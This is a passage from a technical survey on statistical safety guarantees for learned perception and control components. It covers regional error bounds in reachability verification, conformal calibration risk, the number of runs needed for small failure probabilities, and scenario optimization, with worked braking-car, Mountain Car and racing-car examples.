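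At the next step, the tool widens a set that is already too wide. Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, shows how quickly this adds up. The engine's thrust lies between −1 and 1, and each step adds 0.0015 times the thrust to the velocity. If we ignore the slope of the hill and any later corrections by the controller, an estimation error that changes the thrust by 0.1 at only the first step shifts the car's position by about 0.013 after 90 steps. The same error ten steps before the end shifts it by only a tenth as much, which is why the search prioritizes early steps. If the thrust is off by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, the final position is off by 0.60, a third of the length of the track. Such a run may never happen, but the error bound permits it, so the reachable set has to include it.

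With regional error bounds, a reachable set can straddle the boundary between two regions. The state could then be in either region, so Verisig has to analyze both cases, each with its own error interval. Each branch can split again at later boundaries, and splits are more common when there are more regions or the reachable sets are wider.

An extra region can occasionally save time, because tighter bounds keep the reachable sets narrow. In the study by Waite and colleagues, the computation took an average of 2,405 seconds with two regions, 2,084 with three and 5,249 with seven. To save time, they discarded any branch that lay entirely inside another. Without this step, seven regions took 11,605 seconds and produced reachable sets of the same size.

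When the number of branches exceeds a preset limit, the later paper also merges those whose centres are close together, enclosing each group in a single larger set. The result is still sound, but each enclosure may add states that the system cannot reach.

### The Mountain Car study

In this study, a convolutional network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and a small neural network chooses the thrust. Geng and colleagues trained the perception network on images of varying contrast and then blurred the images in all 4,000 recorded runs, so the perception errors were larger in some parts of the track than in others. The guarantee still holds because the calibration and test runs had the same kind of blur.

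The experiment used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate them and 2,000 to test them, with δ = 0.05. The comparison method was the time weighting of Cleaveland and colleagues, fitted on 50, 100, 150 or 200 runs. The table shows selected results, where total width is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over 90 steps and coverage is the share of test runs in which every error stayed within its bound.

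| Method | Total width | Largest width at one step | Verification time (hours) | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions, equal budgets | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| 7 regions, optimised budgets | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 | 94.8% |
| 4 regions, optimised budgets | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 | 95.2% |
| 2 regions, optimised budgets | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 | 95.2% |
| Time weights, fitted on 200 runs | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

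Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21 per cent compared with the best time-based result, but verification took about five times as long. Using two or three regions did worse than time weights. The difference in coverage, one percentage point, could easily be due to chance in the calibration and test samples. The time-based results ranged from 5.508 to 6.611, depending on how many runs were used to fit the weights, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Optimising the budgets changed the total width by less than 4 per cent in every case.

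Waite and colleagues also tested a single region, which is equivalent to using one unweighted maximum for the whole run. The reachable set was then up to 0.939 wide, more than half the track. Time weights reduced the maximum width to 0.225, and seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115. Where the regions were divided mattered as well as how many there were. With regions of equal size, the maximum width was 0.230 for four regions but 0.520 for five.

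The runs begin anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues computed the reachable sets in their comparison only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, in 200 slices. The later paper reports the same number and width of slices, which would also cover only a fifth of the starting interval. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a safety claim about all the runs would need reachable sets for the whole interval.

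### The racing-car study

The racing car is one-tenth scale and has to take a corner between walls. A network and a particle filter (an algorithm that tracks many possible states at once) use LiDAR scans to estimate how far the car has strayed from a reference path in direction and distance. The controller steers fully left or right, depending on the sign of the total error. Geng and colleagues again recorded 4,000 runs, this time using 1,000 to choose regions, 1,000 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. They divided the track in two dimensions and kept the 95 per cent target.

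The best regional version had nine regions and gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 m², about half a per cent less than the 2.469 m² from the best time-based version. It was the only one of the paper's 12 regional versions with a smaller area than the best time-based version. The regional method had a clearer advantage in the guaranteed distance from the walls, which was 20.95 cm for the nine-region version and at most 19.99 cm for the time-based versions. Every regional version with more than two cuts guaranteed over 20 cm, but both versions with two cuts guaranteed less than 17 cm.

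The difference in area is probably small partly because every run had the same throttle setting and started in the same small box. The cars would then reach the corner at about the same time, so time weights could capture most of the variation in error. The union bound over regions probably also contributed. The nine-region version covered 97.5 per cent of test runs when 95 per cent would have been enough, so its bounds were probably wider than necessary.

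The nine-region version is the one that took 212.5 hours to verify, as noted earlier, against 195.5 hours for the time-based version with the smallest area. The times were similar because most of the branching came from the controller. Whenever the reachable set for the total error contained zero, Verisig had to consider steering both left and right. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches to 300 per step in these tests and then varied the limit for the nine-region version:

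| Maximum branches per step | Time (hours) | Guaranteed distance from walls (cm) | Total area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.3 | 8.99 | 3.885 |
| 50 | 73.7 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 500 | 335.8 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

Using more than 100 branches reduced the area but did not improve the guaranteed distance. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before there are enough branches for merging to make a difference. An engineer who only needs to show that the car avoids the walls could therefore stop at 100 branches and save about half the time.

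Geng and colleagues suggest combining regions with the weighting method to avoid dividing δ between the regions. Each run would then have a single score, the largest product of a region's weight wᵢ and the run's largest error in that region. If C is the calibrated bound on this score, the error bound in region i is C/wᵢ, and all the regional bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights, like the regions, would have to come from separate runs.

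## What the stated probability means and how many runs it needs

Calibration produces one bound q and one failure probability δ, however the engineer scores the runs. The guarantee behind δ is marginal, which means it averages over both the calibration runs and the new run. But the engineer usually calibrates once and then operates the system many times with the same q. The relevant risk is then ρ, the probability that a new run's score exceeds this q, with the calibration data fixed. Nobody can measure ρ exactly, but an exact formula describes how it varies from one calibration sample to another.

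### The risk left after calibration

The formula assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution and that the scores have a continuous distribution. Let m be the number of calibration scores above q. In the braking example with N = 999 and δ = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score, so m = 9.

To find the probability that ρ is larger than some level ε, consider the score s that a new run exceeds with probability exactly ε. Each calibration run also exceeds s with probability ε, independently of the others, so the number of calibration runs above s has a binomial distribution. The risk ρ is larger than ε exactly when q is below s, which happens exactly when at most m calibration runs are above s. Therefore

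P(ρ > ε) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, m,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. These are the tail probabilities of a Beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and N − m. Its mean is μ = (m + 1)/(N + 1) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(N + 2).

Vovk (2012) proved the binomial formula in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Calafiore (2026) derives the Beta form in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*. The idea is older than conformal prediction, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces it to the statistician Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance intervals, which contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that the same law also appears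 in scenario optimization.

In the braking example, the true risk ρ has a mean of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. Nine calibration samples in ten give a risk between 0.54 and 1.57 per cent, and about 46 per cent give a risk above 1 per cent. The marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. If some scores are equal, the true risk tends to be lower. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the Beta law then gives a lower bound on coverage.

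The law also roughly accounts for the spread in coverage that Cleaveland and colleagues measured on the F16. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points with 900 runs left for calibration and 0.89 with 600. Both are slightly below the measured values, and the limited number of test runs would explain a small excess.

More runs narrow the spread, but slowly. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) uses the law to calculate how many runs are needed to keep coverage within a chosen distance of its target. An engineer would need about 38,000 runs to keep ρ between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent in 95 per cent of calibration samples.

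People can easily overstate how many independent runs a data set contains. For example, a hundred runs recorded on one foggy morning share the same weather, so they are not a hundred independent draws from a year of driving.

### Certificates issued only after a pass

δ does not limit the failure rate among approved systems, because engineers issue a certificate only if q is small enough for the proof to succeed. The Beta law shows how far this selection can push the failure rate above δ.

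In the braking car example with N = 99 and δ = 0.05, the bound q is the 95th smallest score. The proof succeeds if q is at most 4 m, which means that at most four of the 99 scores exceeded 4 m. If the network's score really exceeds 4 m in 10 per cent of runs, and each of these runs ends in a collision, then an average of 9.9 of the 99 calibration runs will exceed 4 m. But there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that four or fewer will. When that happens, the engineer certifies that the car stops in time with probability at least 0.95. Any such certificate for this network is false, because the true probability is 0.90.

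None of this violates the marginal guarantee, which limits only the probability that a pass and a failure occur together. For this network, that probability is 0.025 × 0.10, or 0.25 per cent, far below the 5 per cent allowed.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, work out what such a guarantee does imply for the cases that pass. They study software agents that plan with a learned model of the world. An agent there adopts a new behaviour only if its predicted advantage exceeds a calibrated bound on the model's error. If p is the probability of passing such a check and δ limits the probability that a case passes and is also a mistake, their argument gives

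P(mistake | pass) ≤ δ/p.

For the braking network, δ/p is about 2, so the formula gives no limit. They also construct a worst case for selection, where the error is 1 in a share δ of cases and 0 in the rest, and the bound is always 0. The marginal coverage is 1 − δ, as required, but the bound fails every time for a user who looks only at the cases where the error is 1. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) raises the same problem for scientists who calibrate predictions for many drug candidates but then study only the most promising ones.

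If the engineer recalibrates the same bad network on fresh runs each time it fails, it has an even chance of passing within 27 attempts. The share of certificates that are false also depends on how many of the submitted networks are bad. Suppose a company tests 1,000 networks, of which 100 exceed 4 m in 1 per cent of runs and 900 do so in 10 per cent. Nearly all the good ones pass, along with about 23 of the bad ones, so almost one certificate in five is false.

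### A bound that holds for most calibration samples

A calibration-conditional guarantee limits the probability that a bad component passes. It states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration sample, the risk ρ is at most ε. If the proof succeeds with q, every unsafe run must have an error above q. So when ρ is at most ε, the system fails in at most a share ε of runs, and the certificate is true. A false certificate therefore requires a calibration sample for which ρ exceeds ε, which has probability at most β. This argument works whatever rule the engineer uses to decide whether q is good enough.

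To get such a guarantee, the engineer moves q up the list of scores until the binomial formula gives P(ρ > ε) ≤ β. With N = 99 and ε = β = 0.05, q is the 98th smallest score, so a pass allows at most one run to exceed the tolerance. The table gives the probability of a pass under each of the two rules.

| True share of runs above 4 m | Pass with the 95th score (marginal) | Pass with the 98th score (calibration-conditional) |
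|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 73.9% |
| 5% | 44.5% | 3.9% |
| 6% | 28.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.04% |

A network just over the 5 per cent limit passes almost half the time under the marginal rule, but less than 4 per cent of the time under the stricter one. However, a network five times better than required also fails the stricter rule about a quarter of the time. For the company with 1,000 networks, the stricter rule would produce about 74 certificates, and probably none of them would be false.

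Still, β limits the probability that a bad network receives a certificate, not the probability that an issued certificate is false. If every network a company submits is bad, at most a share β of them receive certificates, but all of those certificates are false. A company that tests several versions and keeps whichever passes should divide β among them. With 20 versions and β = 0.05, each version gets 0.0025. For ε = 0.01 and no runs allowed above the bound, each version then needs 597 runs, only about twice the 299 needed when testing a single version.

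In the example with 999 runs, a guarantee at ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05 uses the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. If only two runs exceeded 4 m, the 995th score is below 4 m and the proof still succeeds. The car then fails to stop in at most 1 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample.

Lindemann and colleagues give two simpler corrections from Vovk's work that avoid the binomial sum. The first raises the quantile level from 1 − ε to 1 − ε + √(ln(1/β)/2N). At ε = 0.01 with 999 runs, this adds 0.039 to 0.99, which takes the level above 1 and makes q infinite. A finite bound requires about 15,000 runs with this correction and about 1,700 with the second, which is intended for small failure probabilities. The exact formula needs only 299, so there is little reason to use either correction when the allowed risk is small.

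Researchers disagree about whether this kind of guarantee is suitable for safety certificates. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) examines a method that scores each run as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Calibration returns either the set {0}, which looks like a safety certificate, or the set {0, 1}, which covers every outcome and so carries no information. If the true risk exceeds ε, {0} always falls short of its promised coverage, and the method reaches its stated confidence only by returning {0, 1} often enough. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the method does not estimate the risk and recommend a standard binomial confidence interval, such as Clopper–Pearson.

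They are right that nobody should read 1 − β as the probability that a particular certificate is true. But their objection does not affect the rule described above, which issues no certificate when the result is uninformative. For fixed N, ε and β, that rule passes exactly the same samples as a check that the upper Clopper–Pearson limit is at most ε. The interval is more informative, though, because for 2 exceedances in 999 runs it gives the 0.63 per cent limit mentioned earlier, while the fixed rule gives only "at most 1 per cent".

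With the conformal version, the engineer also has to choose the error level before seeing the calibration data. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal set it from the number of violations observed, which breaks the guarantee. Dividing β between all N + 1 possible counts restores the guarantee. In tests on a simulated oscillator with β = 10⁻⁹, the corrected method gave an average risk bound of 2.80 per cent from 1,500 runs, compared with 2.26 per cent for the binomial limit. With 15,000 runs, the figures were 0.84 and 0.73 per cent. The binomial limit is lower because it already allows for an unknown count, so β doesn't have to be divided.

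### How many runs a small failure probability needs

A finite marginal bound needs at least 1/δ − 1 runs. With exactly that many, q is the largest score in the sample. The risk averaged over calibration samples is then exactly δ, but the actual risk ρ for a given sample is often higher. For N = 99 and δ = 0.01, ρ exceeds 1 per cent in 37 per cent of calibration samples and 3 per cent in about 5 per cent of them.

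The smallest sample for a calibration-conditional guarantee also uses the largest score. The risk then exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, the chance that none of the N runs lands in the worst share ε of the distribution. Setting this to at most β gives

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

The same formula applies when the tolerance comes from a proof and no run may exceed it. For β = 0.05 and small ε, it gives about 3/ε runs. The last column of the table gives the recording time for the calibration-conditional numbers, at 5 seconds per approach to the obstacle.

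| δ or ε | Runs for a finite marginal bound | Runs for a calibration-conditional bound, β = 0.05 | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | 4.2 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 | 42 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | 173 days |

These are minimum figures, and an engineer who plans for the minimum takes a considerable risk of failing the test. At ε = 0.01, a network that exceeds its tolerance in only 0.1 per cent of runs has a 26 per cent chance of exceeding it at least once in 299 runs. Allowing one run above the tolerance raises the requirement to 473 runs, and allowing two raises it to 628. The engineer has to choose the allowance before testing or use the binomial limit for the number of runs observed above the tolerance.

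Increasing the confidence takes fewer extra runs than reducing the risk ε, because the minimum number of runs depends on the logarithm of β. At ε = 0.01, moving from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence increases the minimum from 299 to 688 runs, whereas reducing ε by a factor of ten always takes about ten times as many runs.

### From runs to hours and fleets

A risk per run is hard to judge without knowing how many runs occur. If a car approaches ten obstacles an hour and each approach fails with probability at most ε, the risk per hour is at most 10ε by the union bound. A limit of 1 per cent per run allows a risk of up to 10 per cent per hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for one hour a day, makes 10,000 approaches a day and could average 100 failures a day at that limit. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the fleet would average at most one failure every 100 days.

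Cars that use the same calibrated bound are all affected by the same calibration sample. Suppose the bound is calibrated on 999 runs at δ = 0.01 and the cars then make a million approaches. On average, 10,000 approaches will exceed the bound. If the probability ρ of exceeding it were exactly 1 per cent, chance would typically move that total by only about 100. But ρ varies between calibration samples, which typically moves the total by about 3,100. An operator who plans for 10,000 failures could therefore face 15,000, because the higher failure rate would apply to every car at once.

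Targets in safety-critical industries are much smaller. Regulators ask that each potentially catastrophic failure condition in a large passenger aircraft occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. If a learned component faced ten relevant situations an hour, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the formula, this would take about 30 billion runs without an exceedance, or about 4,700 years of recording at 5 seconds per run. A simulator could produce more runs in parallel, but the resulting bound would apply to the simulator.

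Butler and Finelli (1993) reached this conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testing would have to last to establish failure rates around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, and found the times impractical even with many copies running in parallel. They also rejected the common workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that to the required precision would take just as much testing.

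Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with data. When very little is known beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of surviving another t hours. A year of faultless operation therefore supports a prediction for roughly the next year, not for the next 100,000 years.

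*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula in the table to self-driving cars, using miles instead of runs. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

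This limit also applies to a claim that combines a proof with calibration. The proof can show that small errors are harmless, but the stated failure probability ε comes entirely from calibration, which needs about 3/ε runs regardless of the proof.

### Ways to need fewer runs

Every method that gets below 3/ε replaces missing data with an assumption. Statisticians often extrapolate from the largest observed errors to still larger ones. Extreme value theory suggests a formula for this, the generalized Pareto distribution. Above a high threshold u, it approximates the scores by

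P(R > u + y | R > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) determines how quickly the tail falls off. As ξ approaches 0 the tail becomes exponential, a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that errors have a maximum size.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche et al., 2025) addresses the case where δ is below 1/(N + 1), which makes the standard bound infinite. It fits a distribution from extreme value theory to the calibration scores. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, notes that the method's coverage guarantee is asymptotic and depends on further assumptions. The guarantee therefore becomes accurate only as the sample grows, but the method is used because the sample is small.

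In the braking example, the estimate of a rare error depends heavily on ξ. Nine of the 999 scores lie above 3.1 m. If σ is 0.4 m, the error that only one run in a million exceeds is 4.3 m with ξ = −0.3, 6.7 m with ξ = 0, and 22 m with ξ = 0.3. Nine scores determine ξ only to within about 0.3, so the data cannot distinguish these cases. A threshold below 3.1 m would bring in more scores, but they would be less informative about extreme errors. The extrapolation also assumes that the worst errors belong to the same tail as the observed ones. If the 999 runs included none of the white lorries from the earlier example, no fit to the other errors would reveal the problem.

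There is little evidence on how well tail models work with conformal prediction. *Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026) compared several methods for forecasting rare macroeconomic events, and the extreme-value alternatives failed to close the gap in coverage. Across 200 random calibration sets, the range of scores explained up to 85 per cent of the variation in coverage, while the number of rare events explained 2 per cent. Choosing a more diverse calibration set raised coverage at the six-month horizon from 67.8 to 81.4 per cent. Economic series are short and each month depends on the last, so the result may not apply to independent driving runs. Choosing calibration items for their diversity also breaks exchangeability, so the improvement has no standard conformal guarantee.

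Importance sampling collects more runs in difficult conditions and weights each run by how common its conditions are. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is in fog. If 2,995 foggy runs all stay within the tolerance, the risk in fog is at most 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence, so fog adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the overall risk. Ordinary sampling would need about three million runs to include that many foggy ones. The other 999 drives in 1,000 are in clear weather. Showing that they also add at most 10⁻⁶ takes another three million runs, unless the engineer assumes that clear weather is safe. The method therefore requires knowing how common each condition is and which ones are dangerous.

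*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many sampled runs it takes to recover a reachable set to within a distance r. Bounding the missed probability is not enough for this, because a reachable region with very little probability can lie far from everything in the sample. The paper proves that, under regularity conditions, the number of independent runs needed grows roughly as (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state dimensions, T is the time horizon and L limits how quickly nearby states can separate. With six dimensions, halving r takes about 64 times as many runs. In the paper's experiments, an adversarial search for informative starting states reduced the number of runs needed, but the number still grew with dimension in much the same way.

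Prior evidence can also substitute for runs. If an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a component's risk is at most 10⁻⁶, and believes that it is otherwise 10⁻³, then after 2,995 runs without an exceedance the engineer should be about 99.95 per cent sure. But almost all of that confidence came from the prior. If the prior had included a risk of 10⁻⁵, the runs would hardly have lowered its probability, because a component with that risk would pass the same test 97 per cent of the time. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to claims of very high reliability, which an assessor can reach only by starting with a strong belief that did not come from the testing.

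Finally, the engineer can enlarge the margin in the proof. If the car brakes at 20 m instead of 15 m, it tolerates overestimates of up to 9 m instead of 4 m. The true risk may fall greatly, and the component is much more likely to pass. But the number of runs needed stays the same, because 999 runs with no error above 9 m give the same upper limit on the risk, about 0.3 per cent, as 999 runs with no error above 4 m. To claim a smaller probability from the extra 5 m, the engineer needs a model of the tail, which has the difficulties described above.

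The exception is a margin that covers every possible error. Suppose the software discards any estimate that exceeds a reliable second sensor's reading by more than a fixed amount, and brakes when it does so. The estimates it keeps can then be too high by at most that amount plus the second sensor's own error, so the proof covers every run in which the second sensor stays within its specification. Safety no longer requires calibrating the network, but the claim now depends on how often the second sensor fails.

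## Scenario optimization and its relation to conformal calibration

Conformal calibration bounds the error of a finished system. An engineer who can still change the system, for example by making the car brake at 20 m instead of 15 m, may prefer to use the recorded runs to choose the braking threshold. Braking too early stops the car needlessly far from obstacles, so the best threshold is the lowest one that is safe enough.

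"Safe enough" can be written as a chance constraint. Let x be the decision, ω a random case such as a run, and g(x, ω) a number that is positive when the decision fails in that case. The engineer wants the cheapest x that satisfies

P(g(x, ω) > 0) ≤ ε.

Nobody can check this condition directly without knowing the distribution of ω. Scenario optimization, which Calafiore and Marco Campi developed from 2005 onwards, uses samples instead:

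1. Draw N independent cases.
2. Find the cheapest x that works in all of them, or in all but r that the engineer discards.
3. Bound the risk ρ, the probability that x fails in a new case.

In the braking example, suppose a safety driver holds the speed at 10 m/s in every recorded run until the car is 11 m from the obstacle, so the estimates do not depend on the braking threshold. With threshold x, the car brakes at the first estimate of x or less, and it stops in time if it is then at least 11 m away. Run i is therefore safe for every threshold of at least xᵢ, where xᵢ is the smallest estimate in the run. The scenario solution is the largest xᵢ, or the (r + 1)-th largest if the engineer discards r runs.

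### Support constraints

A sampled case is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. With no discards, the braking threshold has one support constraint, the run with the largest xᵢ. The shortest interval that contains N recorded errors has two, the smallest and largest errors. A new error falls outside that interval only if it is the smallest or largest of all N + 1, which has probability 2/(N + 1).

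The threshold problem has one decision variable, and the interval problem has two, the interval's lower and upper ends. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. A problem is convex if its cost is convex and, in each case, any weighted average of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. If a convex problem always has exactly d support constraints, it is called fully supported. Its risk without discards then follows the binomial formula from the previous section, with d − 1 in place of m, the number of scores above the bound.

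Adding a decision variable therefore requires as much extra data as allowing one more exceedance. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, one variable requires 299 runs, two require 473, ten require 1,568 and 1,000 require about 105,000, so the method suits controllers with few parameters. The formula also would not cover training a neural network, because that is not a convex problem.

### The bridge in both directions

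O'Sullivan and colleagues derive scenario bounds from conformal prediction and conformal bounds from scenario theory. In the first direction, they start with a fully supported problem without discards. They add the new case to the sample, solve the problem again with all N + 1 cases, and use each case's value of g at that solution as its score. The d support constraints score 0, because they hold the solution in place, and every other case scores below 0. There are two possibilities:

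- If the old decision works in the new case, adding the case does not change the solution. The new case scores below 0, so at least d cases score higher.
- If the old decision fails in the new case, the solution has to change, and the new case becomes one of the d support constraints.

By exchangeability, the new case is one of the d support constraints with probability d/(N + 1), which is therefore the mean risk. The argument uses the same cases to choose the decision and to certify it, which split conformal prediction does not allow. It is valid here because the scores come from a solution computed from all N + 1 cases, with the new case handled the same way as the others. Statisticians call this full conformal prediction.

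In the second direction, choosing a conformal quantile becomes a scenario problem with one variable: minimise q subject to all but r of the scores being at most q. The solution is the largest score left after discarding the r largest. If r = N − ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, this is the conformal bound. Scenario theory shows that the risk follows the Beta law, with mean (r + 1)/(N + 1), which is at most δ.

The two methods therefore set the braking threshold by the same calculation. With N = 999 and δ = 0.01, r is 9 and the threshold is the tenth largest xᵢ. The mean risk is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. On the same runs, this threshold is also no higher than the one from the worst-case proof, which requires braking at 14.1 m given the earlier bound of 3.1 m on the overestimate. No xᵢ exceeds 11 m plus the largest overestimate in its run, so the tenth largest xᵢ is at most 14.1 m. It may be much lower, because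 a large overestimate far from the obstacle does not affect xᵢ.

### Discarded cases

Calafiore extends the first direction to problems with discards. His argument does not need convexity. It needs a rule that divides the sampled cases into those it discards, those that shape the decision, and the rest, any of which could be removed without changing the decision. The argument goes as follows:

1. Add the new case to the N sampled ones and apply the rule to all N + 1.
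2. Suppose the rule neither discards the new case nor uses it to shape the decision. Removing the case then changes nothing, so the decision is the one that the original N cases gave.
3. Since the rule kept the new case, that decision works in it.
4. A new case can therefore violate the decision only if the rule would have discarded it or it would have shaped the decision.
5. In the fully supported convex case, r + d of the N + 1 cases are of these two kinds. By exchangeability, the new case is one of them with probability (r + d)/(N + 1), so the mean risk is at most this number.

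With N = 999, two variables and ten discards, the bound is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent. Calafiore notes that this formula was already known and that only the explanation is new. The result covers only the mean risk.

Step 2 can fail under a natural rule for discarding cases. Suppose an engineer wants the shortest interval that covers all but one of four errors: 0, 8, 10 and 17 cm. That interval runs from 8 to 17 and leaves out 0. The 10 cm error lies strictly inside it, yet without that error, the shortest interval covering all but one of the rest would run from 0 to 8 and leave out 17.

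For general discarding rules, O'Sullivan and colleagues give a mean bound that is larger by a factor of C(r + d − 1, r). In the example with two variables and ten discards, this raises the bound from 1.2 to 13.2 per cent. They avoid the factor by repeatedly discarding all the support constraints and solving again, which removes both ends of the interval at each stage. Conformal calibration does not have this problem because it has only one variable, and the factor is then always 1.

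### Which method to use

Conformal calibration is better when the predictor is fixed and only one number, the error bound, remains to be set. Scenario optimization is better for choosing several parameters of a controller or safe set from the same samples. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that an interval predictor with several adjustable parameters is a scenario program with that many variables, while a conformal predictor has one.

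A third option is to design on some of the samples and count failures on the rest. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reachable sets with 3,000 simulated runs and β = 10⁻⁹. It compared the results with a scenario method that used all the runs for design and derived the risk from the number of support constraints. That method found the number by solving the problem again with each run left out in turn.

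| System | Method | Risk bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | All 3,000 runs for design | 3.5% | 22 minutes |
| Oscillator | 1,500 for design, 1,500 for testing | 1.8% | 10–15 seconds |
| Quadrotor | All 3,000 runs for design | 5.1% | 5.5 hours |
| Quadrotor | 1,000 for design, 2,000 for testing | 1.9% | 35–50 seconds |

The sets were almost the same size, so separate testing was clearly better in these cases. But the problems were not convex, which makes scenario bounds weaker. For a fully supported convex problem with two variables, using all 3,000 runs for design would give a bound of about 0.8 per cent, while testing on half of them would give at least 1.4 per cent, even with no failures.

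In their later comparison, Dietrich and colleagues conclude that scenario optimization with discards needs fewer samples than conformal prediction. Their example with 1,047 samples doesn't show this, because the two methods had different targets. The conformal quantile was set for an average risk of 5 per cent, which means leaving out 51 samples. The scenario program was set for a risk of at most 5 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ and left out six. For the stricter target, the exact binomial formula allows either method to leave out 15.

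### Checking a learned safe set

Researchers have used both methods to check safe sets that a neural network has learned. The underlying theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, assigns each state a value equal to the smallest margin from collision along the trajectory that starts there, under the best possible control. States with a value of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which a collision is unavoidable. Computing the values on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state dimensions. DeepReach instead trains a network to approximate the values, but the network's errors can make unsafe states look safe.

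Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check the result by simulation:

1. Choose a level and let the candidate safe set S contain every state whose learned value is above it.
2. Draw N states from S, simulate a run from each under the learned controller, and count the number k that end in a collision.
3. Use the binomial formula with this k to find a risk ε, with β set to 10⁻¹⁶.

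Their earlier method, in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), allowed no unsafe samples, so a few bad states could force it to give up much of the safe set. The newer paper shows the difference on a system with nine state dimensions, in which three cars must avoid one another. The test used 3,684,118 samples, the number the formula requires for ε = 10⁻⁵ if no sample is unsafe. The earlier method certified a safe volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999 per cent. Lowering the level to 99.974 per cent raised the volume to 0.81.

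When too many samples are unsafe, Lin and Bansal retrain the network on simulated outcomes, giving much more weight to errors that make a state look too safe. The table gives the safe volume certified at 99.99 per cent before and after retraining.

| Task | State dimensions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
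| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The objection noted in the previous section, that the proofs behind this method need k to be fixed before sampling, also applies to the work of O'Sullivan and colleagues. Their numbers still hold if S is fixed before the states are drawn, because the same formula then gives the Clopper–Pearson limit. Trying many levels and keeping the best also does little harm, since even a million attempts would raise the probability of a false bound only to 10⁻¹⁰.

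More seriously, the risk applies only to states drawn at random from S. States near the edge of S are the most likely to have learned values on the wrong side of the level. A safety filter lets another controller drive until the system approaches that edge, so it would encounter such states far more often than random sampling does. The guarantee also excludes worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work.

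Other researchers try to control the network's errors directly. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) encloses the true reachable set between two formally proved approximations, without sampling. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train the network to err on the safe side. They prove that if its error in the underlying equation is bounded everywhere, raising the level by that bound times the time horizon makes the set safe. But they note that a finite sample can give only a probabilistic estimate of the largest error.

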